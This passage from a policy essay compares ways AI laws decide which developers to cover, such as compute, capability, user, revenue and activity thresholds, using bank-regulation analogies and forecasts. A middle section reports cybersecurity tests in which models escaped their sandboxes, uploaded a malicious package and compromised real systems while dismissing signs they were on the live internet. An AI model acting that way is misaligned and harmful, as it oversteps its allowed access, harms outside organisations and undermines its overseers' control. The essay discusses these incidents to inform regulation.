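A dangerous company can also stay outside a trigger without trying to. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets. The strictest American banking rules applied automatically only from $250 billion, so the bank was under lighter ones. It failed the following March, and officials had to treat it as a danger to the whole financial system. The government guaranteed all of its deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit of $250,000, and the Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending programme for other banks.

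Total assets were a poor guide because much of the danger came from the bank's depositors. Many were wealthy customers from the technology industry with more in their accounts than insurance covered. They withdrew their money after the bank announced it needed to raise capital, according to an Associated Press report in the Southeast Missourian. A threshold for uninsured deposits would probably have identified the bank.

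The asset threshold was only part of the problem. The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of its own conduct found first that directors and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify. Its last finding, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, was that a shift in the stance of supervisory policy had reduced standards and impeded supervision.

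After Congress raised the threshold in 2018, the bank faced lower requirements for capital and for liquidity (cash and assets it could sell quickly). In a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review said higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, disputes that the 2018 law was to blame and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises.

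Silicon Valley Bank was only a partial false negative, because supervisors were already examining it and had found some of its problems. A lower threshold would have given them stricter rules to enforce, but it would not have made them act sooner on what they knew. An AI law could fail in the same way if a covered developer submitted its reports and nobody followed up on them.

### Strong models trained with little compute

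The best-known AI model to combine strong capability with low training compute is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

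DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set as the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Meta used more than eleven times as much compute on Llama 3.1 405B, yet V3 did better on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison.

The EU presumption is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones. V3 came close to matching them but used too little compute to trigger the presumption. A strong model is not necessarily dangerous, and V3 did not cause a catastrophe. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, but the American state laws have no equivalent provision.

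Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is a more recent example. It uses 32 billion parameters per token. Moonshot trained the original K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more, which gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and some other compute that the EU counts. The omitted compute would have to equal about 70% of the estimate to bring the model over the EU line, and 16 times the estimate to reach 10^26. An independent safety evaluation compared K2.5 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the leading models at the time. According to Lawfare, it found that K2.5 "performs competitively on structured cyber security tasks" but was not as good at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

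A user threshold would do no better with these models, because nobody can count the people who run downloaded copies. A capability trigger could cover them if someone tested them, but the US framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. An authority could designate either developer after reading the test results, but it would then have to enforce its decision against a company in China whose model was already on other people's computers.

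### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The OpenAI case, a breach of Hugging Face, involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment.

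Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

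At first, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a September reassessment that added a fourth incident, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly.

A count of users would have given no warning of this. The internal research model had no public users, and the organisations the models attacked were not harmed as customers. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it ships with its public models, which it believes would have blocked the behaviour, so the version people were using was safer than the version under test. ChatGPT does have enough users to trigger duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, but those duties apply to it as a search engine and have little to do with how OpenAI tests hacking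 skills.

A compute trigger does better. Both companies almost certainly train models above 10^26 FLOP, and the state laws place their duties on the developer, so they can cover the developer's conduct before a release. A capability trigger is weaker here because the harm happened while testers were measuring the capability, and a trigger that depends on the test result can't bring in precautions during the test.

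The cases an activity test misses would depend on its wording. If a law covered any unreleased model that could use the open internet, Anthropic's runs would have met the condition, but Anthropic would have declared in good faith that they did not, because neither it nor its testing partner knew about the open connection. If the law covered models that act for more than a day without human approval, it would have covered only some of the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. It would be safer to cover testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off, because the developer always knows about that activity.

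### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

Even a model far above the EU's compute threshold may fall outside the AI Act while its developer is still testing it. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that nobody has placed on the market or put into service. This exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

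The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the risk arises once the technology exists, before any release, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption were that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment.

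Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies.

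Each way around the exemption has a difficulty. "Real-world testing" suggests a trial that a developer plans, so it fits an accident badly. Treating all internal use as market placement would leave very little of an exemption that lawmakers plainly intended to matter. The Commission has a better argument, which is that developers must notify it of a model above the compute threshold. That duty can arise before training ends, so the Act is evidently meant to govern some of what happens before release. But a duty to send a notice is much narrower than a duty to run tests safely, and a court might well accept the first without the second. If the companies win, no reduction in the compute threshold would bring these incidents under the Act.

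### Attacks from below the frontier

The testing incidents involved some of the most advanced models in the world, but most of the attackers that worried cybersecurity agencies in the autumn of 2026 used cheaper ones. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models, or closed models accessed through illegal resellers, with software that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion.

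ARTEX was the most prominent of these tools. Its developer released it free for authorised security testing, and criminals soon adopted it. An FBI alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a system. ARTEX contains no model of its own and can work with Claude and GPT as well as Chinese models, but attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributed this to the models' combination of ability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails.

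The FBI gave no training compute for the Flash models, but there is reason to expect the models attackers favour to fall below a law's compute threshold. Low running costs make a model attractive to criminals, and a model that uses fewer parameters for each token both costs less to run and needs less compute per training token. A model that uses 15 billion parameters per token would reach 10^25 FLOP only after about 110 trillion training tokens, more than seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

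Any trigger that applies only to models would miss ARTEX. An activity test that named automated hacking tools would cover it, but would help little if the law applied only after release. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer took the software down on October 8, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating.

Much of the harm these triggers missed was real, but heavier oversight of developers would not have prevented it. The British agency found that the tools exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave a typical attacker no new capability, but let attackers work faster, more persistently and at lower cost. Ordinary good security could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. An outside audit of DeepSeek might have led to better guardrails, but users can strip guardrails from an open-weight model.

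### A powerful model and no product

A developer might also choose not to release its best model. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and the company said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within months. Suppose a similar company spends $2 billion a year, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only to speed up its own research.

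Such a company has no users and no revenue, so it would owe only the basic duties under the American state laws. The EU's threshold is 30 times lower, but the company could argue that it had never placed the model on the market. The federal capability review would be of little use, since officials reportedly want to see models close to launch and this one has no launch. Ball and Ramakrishnan's billion-dollar spending threshold would cover the company in full. Here their proposal most clearly beats the alternatives. An activity test for automated research would also work if the company declared what it was doing.

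An authority with the power to designate could also act, but it would first have to learn that the model existed. If a company has no customers, outsiders can see little of it beyond its fundraising, its chip purchases and what its employees choose to reveal.

### Does a frontier trigger need to catch everything?

Defenders of frontier triggers can reply that the triggers were never meant to catch every dangerous model. New dangers should appear first in the most capable models, so overseeing those models gives everyone else a warning. Other laws already punish hacking and fraud, whichever model the criminal used.

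The value of the warning depends on how long cheaper models take to catch up:

months of exposure = months defenders need − months of head start

Suppose a frontier model learns to exploit a common type of software flaw, and companies need six months to repair their systems. If open models gain the same skill after a year, the repairs are finished in time. If they gain it after two months, attackers have four months to use it. Giving defenders access thirty days early would cut that to three months.

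Closed models' head start over open ones is already very short on some tasks. Kimi K2.5, an open model released in late January 2026, was competitive on structured cyber tasks with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had come out only one to two months earlier, in late November and mid-December. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that by July, open-weight models were approaching the leading companies' cyber capabilities more generally. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that guardrails at the largest companies won't work in the long term, because smaller and cheaper open models will give people the same harmful advice.

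Release dates can make the gap look shorter than it is. K2.5 was still weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which matters more for a serious attack. A company may also be holding back a much stronger model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The head start is probably longest for the newest and most dangerous skills, which supports the case for frontier triggers. But the oversight process has to make use of that head start. Illinois will require an audit once a year, and an open model could match the audited one long before the next audit begins.

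The reply is therefore convincing for dangers that nobody has seen before. It is much weaker once a skill has spread, because a law that still targets frontier developers for that skill targets the wrong ones.

### The price of a wider net

Lawmakers could catch more of these cases by widening a trigger, but this would also produce more false positives. Some experts think the EU's compute threshold already covers too much. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP, which would exempt many unremarkable models. It would also leave Kimi K2.5 below the threshold by a factor of 17, compared with less than 2 now.

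Banking gives a rough idea of how the two errors compare. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost its fund about $20 billion. Alvero and colleagues estimated that the extra rules triggered by the old $50 billion threshold cost a bank 0.11% of its annual profit, or about $1.7 million a year for a bank that earns $1.5 billion. If twenty such banks were covered needlessly, they would lose $33 million a year in total. The rules would then pay for themselves by preventing one failure of this size every 600 years, or every 60 years if they cost ten times as much. This calculation favours covering more banks, but it ignores any loans that the banks stopped making, and the Federal Reserve was unsure that stricter rules would have prevented the failure.

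Some of the burden of oversight would fall on people whose work improves safety. A broad activity test would cover security firms that use automated hacking tools to protect their clients. A small developer that has to pay for an audit may decide not to publish its model's weights, which would prevent other researchers from studying them.

Suppose that an audit costs $1 million and that a lower compute threshold brings in 40 more developers, two of them dangerous. The audits then cost $20 million for each dangerous developer found. That is worth paying if an audit can stop an engineered epidemic, but not if the danger is a hack that the victim could have prevented with better passwords. The autumn's attacks are therefore a weak argument for auditing every developer of a cheap model. The stronger argument is that cheap models are only now acquiring skills that could cause a catastrophe.

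The table assumes that each law can reach the developer and that nobody is gaming it.

| Trigger | Cheap open models | Testing incidents | ARTEX | Developer with no product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Misses DeepSeek-V3 and probably Kimi K2.5 | Catches, unless the law exempts testing | Misses | Catches, unless the law requires a release |
| Measured capability | Catches only if the law tests open weights | Misses, because the harm occurs during the test | Misses, unless testers combine the tool with a model | Misses if testing waits for a launch |
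| Users | Misses downloaded copies | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Revenue or spending | Depends on the developer's accounts | Catches both companies | Misses | Spending catches, revenue misses |
| Designation | Catches if the authority acts before release | Catches if the authority already oversees the developer | Catches only if the authority acts before copies spread | Catches if the authority learns of the model |
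| Activity | Misses, unless the law names something the developer does | Catches if the law names hacking tests without safeguards | Catches, but copies remain | Catches if the law covers internal use |

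## How long each trigger stays accurate

The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP missed DeepSeek-V3 partly because the threshold was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Less than two years later, DeepSeek trained a better model with less than a sixth as much compute, but the threshold had not changed.

At the same time, chips get cheaper, so the same threshold covers more and more companies that nobody meant to oversee.

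### One number for two aims

Lawmakers may want a compute threshold to keep covering every model with a certain dangerous ability, or to keep covering only the leading developers. On the day they set it, one number can do both. Suppose that a model then needs 10^26 FLOP before it can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and that only the leaders train at that scale. If the compute needed for this ability falls by a factor of a each year, and the largest training runs grow by a factor of g, then after t years

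threshold that still covers the ability = 10^26 ÷ a^t

threshold that still covers only the leaders = 10^26 × g^t

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of a, all close to 3 or 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5, the average since 2020. With a = 3 and g = 5, the two thresholds move apart quickly.

| Years later | Still covers the ability (FLOP) | Still covers only the leaders (FLOP) | Ratio |
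|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 225 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3,375 |

A legislature that leaves the compute threshold at 10^26 for three years achieves neither aim. A developer could build the weapon-capable model with 4% of the threshold compute, and the law would cover companies that train at less than 1% of the leaders' scale.

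The value of a is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If a is 2, the ability still takes 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, which is above the EU threshold. If a is 10, it takes 10^23, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. If a is 50, it takes 8 × 10^20, which would cost less than $600 at Heim and Koessler's prices. That is hard to believe, and Epoch's post warns that its estimates rest on few data points and doubtful statistical assumptions. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets an even higher figure by tracking the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. A compute threshold is most likely to miss that model, so this is the right thing to measure, even if 60 turns out to be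 too high.

How fast a compute threshold must fall also depends on where the savings come from. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern model design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If most savings appear only at large scale, small developers gain less from them, and the threshold for a given ability need not fall as quickly. Better training data and distillation are easier for small developers to use. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The EU doesn't count the larger model's training compute, so an EU threshold would have to fall a long way to keep covering models made this way.

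The growth of the largest training runs is better documented, but it may slow. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers may reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Text may also run short. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens in the world, 20 times the roughly 15 trillion that leading models had used. If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, 20 times more data allows 400 times more compute, which fivefold annual growth would use up in less than four years. Even at 3.6-fold growth, the threshold for leaders would have to rise 47-fold in three years.

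### How many models cross the line

By around mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 others that it could not rule out. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many more would follow in three scenarios, which differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many keep up with the leader.

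| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, developers would add an average of 68 models a year between 2027 and 2030. The forecast includes only notable models and counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so a law with a broader definition would cover more. The burden on companies would grow more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can train many. The revenue threshold in the American state laws would also exempt small developers from the heavier duties.

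It is hard to tell which scenario is coming true. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) still described the number above 10^26 as a handful. That would fit the conservative scenario, but developers disclose so little that outsiders often have to infer training compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that had used 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold.

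### Progress that training compute does not show

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training the model learns to predict text, and in post-training it learns to use that knowledge, increasingly through reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From late 2024, new techniques let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. A developer that had needed 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for post-training could then build an equally capable model with 10^25 and 10^24. The American state laws would not cover the new model, and it would be barely above the EU threshold.

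This saving probably happens only once. The EU and New York count reinforcement learning because it is a form of training. Developers have been increasing it quickly, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of tenfold growth every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal pre-training after eight months, and further growth would soon multiply the developer's whole compute budget. Epoch therefore expected GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, to be an exception.

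Inference compute is a more lasting problem, because no existing threshold includes it. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many answers. A training threshold doesn't measure how long a model runs before it answers. The cost of inference offers some protection. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for inference every time, so an amateur may be unable to afford enough of it to get a dangerous ability, though a government or a rich criminal group could.

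Decentralised training, which spreads one training run over several data centres, leaves the total compute and the model's ability about the same but makes the total harder for outsiders to see. Suppose cloud companies must report any customer who uses 10^26 FLOP. A developer that needs 2 × 10^26 could buy 5 × 10^25 from each of four companies, and none of them would report it. Ansari notes that automatic methods for recognising AI training also become less accurate when a developer divides the work among providers. A law that counts the whole run would still apply to the developer, but the regulator would rely more on the developer's own figures.

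Splitting a training run across data centres is difficult because they must keep exchanging updates to the same parameters, and the speed of light limits how fast they can do so. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, late 2024), Dean Ball thought it unlikely that volunteers on home computers would ever train a frontier model together. But he expected steady progress in decentralized training, since large companies, universities and Chinese developers short of chips all stand to benefit.

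### Can lawmakers just update the number?

Ball's main objection to compute thresholds is that if lawmakers raise the threshold to spare start-ups, it soon exempts small models with the abilities that first worried them. He pointed out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one-thirtieth of GPT-4's total.

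Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, went further and questioned whether more compute reliably means more ability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarises her argument, notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to recognise cats in images. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. It also lists small language models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

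These comparisons show how much improved methods can save, but they are weaker evidence about compute than they seem. Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as an 80-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion. The comparisons also set newer models against older ones. Among models of the same age and design, more compute still usually improves performance, which is why companies keep paying for it.

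Defenders of the thresholds reply that lawmakers can change them. Ansari cites researchers who recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, and even Cohere's primer suggests "dynamic" thresholds as one remedy. Changing the threshold works for a law meant to cover only the leaders, because a regulator can observe roughly how fast the largest training runs grow. It doesn't work for a law meant to cover models with a particular ability, because the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold at a rate nobody knows to within a factor of ten, and each reduction would bring in many harmless models along with the dangerous ones.

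### The fight over 10^25 in Congress

This conflict reached Congress in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies". The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, which is one-tenth of the threshold in the state laws it would override.

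David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, criticized the bill in a post on X titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation, Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

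Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer separates the leaders from everyone else, and training at that scale will keep getting cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a final training run of that size costs about $7 million, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Three more years at that pace would reduce the cost to about $2 million. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since most start-ups build on models that other companies have trained. Whether the law reached them would depend largely on how it treated modified models.

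He also assumes that the law should cover only the leaders. A threshold of 10^27 would suit that purpose today, but it would put the low-compute models that attackers have been using even further below the cutoff. DeepSeek-V3 and probably Kimi K2.5 already fall below 10^25. Someone who worries mainly about those models could reasonably object that Anthropic's number is too high.

The draft's critics on the other side objected more to its rigidity. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override the state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. A threshold that only Congress could change would suit compute poorly, because compute grows severalfold a year. After the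 criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

### A pass mark depends on the test

Capability triggers have an advantage as training becomes more efficient. If a law covers any model that can break into a typical hospital network, it covers cheaper models once they acquire that skill, and nobody has to estimate how fast efficiency will improve. The list of covered models grows, but every model added has the ability that worried lawmakers.

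Capability tests can become outdated within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A regulator who reviewed the test every March would have seen scores near zero in 2026 and might have found the test useless for comparing the best models by 2027.

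The setup can also determine which company the law covers. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. With a pass mark of 75%, a law that specified that setup would have covered Fable but not Astra, even though Astra could solve the entire test with different software around it. If the law didn't specify a setup, developers could argue about which one counts. But if it fixed one setup for years, the scores would understate what models can do with newer tools.

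ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and a good hacking or biology test may be harder to exhaust. But such a test can still become outdated when the world changes. If software companies fix a common type of flaw, a test that still flags models for exploiting it produces false positives. If someone invents a better way to run an old model, last year's result may be a false negative. Testers therefore have to retest old models as well as test new ones.

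### Money loses value slowly, but AI companies grow fast

Inflation gradually lowers a dollar threshold in real terms unless someone raises it. In 2010, Congress set the threshold for stricter bank rules at $50 billion in assets and did not index it to inflation. By 2018, consumer prices had risen about 15%, so indexing would have raised the threshold to about $58 billion. Congress instead raised it to $250 billion that year. Banks with less than $100 billion were exempted immediately, and the Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter rules to those between $100 billion and $250 billion.

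Congress raised the threshold to five times its old level because it had decided to oversee fewer banks, and inflation had little to do with the change. A threshold indexed to inflation would still have covered Silicon Valley Bank when it failed. When a legislature reopens a threshold to update it, companies can lobby for a much bigger change, and automatic adjustment removes that opportunity. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule to adjust several of its own thresholds regularly for inflation.

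Growth in the AI industry would make fixed dollar thresholds outdated much faster than inflation would. At 3% a year, inflation would take 23 years to halve the real value of California's $500 million revenue threshold. Epoch AI put recent growth in AI revenue at about threefold a year, and a company that grew that fast from $20 million would pass the threshold in three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold for research spending has the same weakness. A laboratory's budget would rise from $100 million to more than $1 billion within two years if it grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds training costs have grown. Covering more companies is reasonable if bigger companies do more harm, but the thresholds would gradually stop identifying the leaders.

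Later versions of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. As Ball explains, the cost test raises the compute threshold over time because the same money buys more operations. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. After three years of 49% annual gains, it would buy 4.7 × 10^26, just over three times as much. At the growth rate Epoch reports, the largest training runs would grow 125-fold in that time, so the threshold would rise much too slowly to keep up with them.

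### Triggers without a compute or money threshold

User thresholds stay accurate for longer. The Digital Services Act sets its threshold at 45 million users, about 10% of the EU's population, and requires the Commission to adjust the number if the population changes by at least 5%. As chatbots spread, more of them will pass 45 million users, but each will affect that many people, so the extra coverage serves the law's purpose. The method of counting is less durable than the threshold. For example, American regulators kept the UHF discount, which counts only half of a UHF station's potential audience toward ownership limits, long after digital television had removed the reason for it.

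Activity tests become outdated when unusual behaviour becomes ordinary. A law written a few years ago might have treated a model as exceptional if it worked for a full day without human approval. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a full day, so that law could soon cover every company that uses them. New services can also blur the old categories, as broadband did in the United States.

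Designation has no numerical threshold to update, but a list of named models goes out of date quickly when developers release new ones every few months. An authority that names companies has to revise its list less often. Its willingness to designate them may change faster than the technology, as happened at the Financial Stability Oversight Council when American presidents rewrote its guidance.

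### Ways to update a trigger

Laws differ in who can change a threshold and how long it takes.

| Method | Example | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No formula or deadline forces a change |
| Annual review | California's SB 53 | A state department recommends and the legislature decides | Each change needs a new law |
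| Decision by an official | Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency | Outsiders cannot see the threshold or tell when it moves |
| Automatic indexing | US merger notification | Nobody, once the formula exists | The formula may follow the wrong quantity |
| Relative definition | A share of the compute in the largest training run | A regulator who publishes the current figure | One exceptional model can release all the others |

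The EU can, in principle, update its thresholds quickly enough. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act, and can extend that by another three. But the Commission also has to decide whether a threshold should keep covering a given ability or cover the leading models. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, it must update the thresholds in response to developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to track an ability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise one meant for the leading models. The thresholds must also "reflect the state of the art", which favours raising them. The compute threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training*.

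California officials must submit their first recommendations by January 1, 2027. If the legislature acted on them that year, a new threshold would probably take effect in January 2028. Over those twelve months, at the rates in the earlier example, the right threshold for covering the leaders would rise fivefold, while the right threshold for covering a fixed ability would fall to a third of its earlier level. Unless New York and Illinois also amended their laws, companies that now face one threshold would face several.

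Indexing avoids this delay. Every year since 2005, the United States has adjusted the size at which companies must notify the government of a merger, in line with national output. The threshold rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without a new act of Congress. A compute threshold could also rise by a fixed factor each year, but an error in the factor would compound. If the law assumed fivefold annual growth and the leading developers' training compute only tripled each year, the threshold would be almost five times too high after three years. The regulator could avoid forecasting growth by indexing the threshold to the training compute that developers report, if those reports were honest.

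A relative definition describes the leading models directly, for example as those trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's forecast, 11 notable models released in 2030 would meet that test, while 235 models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by then. But developers cannot know how much undisclosed compute their rivals are using, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and publish a threshold at fixed dates.

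One very large training run could also distort the threshold. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If a company then trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and Grok 4 would no longer be covered, though it would be no safer than before. Using the fifth-largest run instead would prevent a single company from causing such a jump.

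Lawmakers could instead define the frontier by capability, as Brundage and colleagues do when they include models up to a year behind the best. That would cover an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3, which trailed the leaders, however little compute it used. But every model would drop out of oversight once the best models were more than a year ahead of it. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is just as dangerous when the best models are two years ahead, and by then many more people can afford to run it.

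## Whether combining triggers works better

A law could cover every model close to the leading models and also keep older models under oversight for as long as tests show they have dangerous abilities. Most recent proposals combine triggers, but their effect depends heavily on whether a developer has to meet one of the triggers or all of them.

### Either test, or both

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers are dangerous. A compute trigger and a capability trigger each miss 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly cover 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. If the law covers anyone who meets either test, a dangerous developer escapes only when both triggers miss it:

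0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If the law covers only those who meet both tests, a dangerous developer escapes when at least one trigger misses it:

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

A both-test law covers fewer harmless developers, 1% compared with 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) under an either-test law.

| Coverage rule | Dangerous developers missed (of 100) | Harmless developers covered (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 20 | 90 |
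| Either of two | 4 | 171 |
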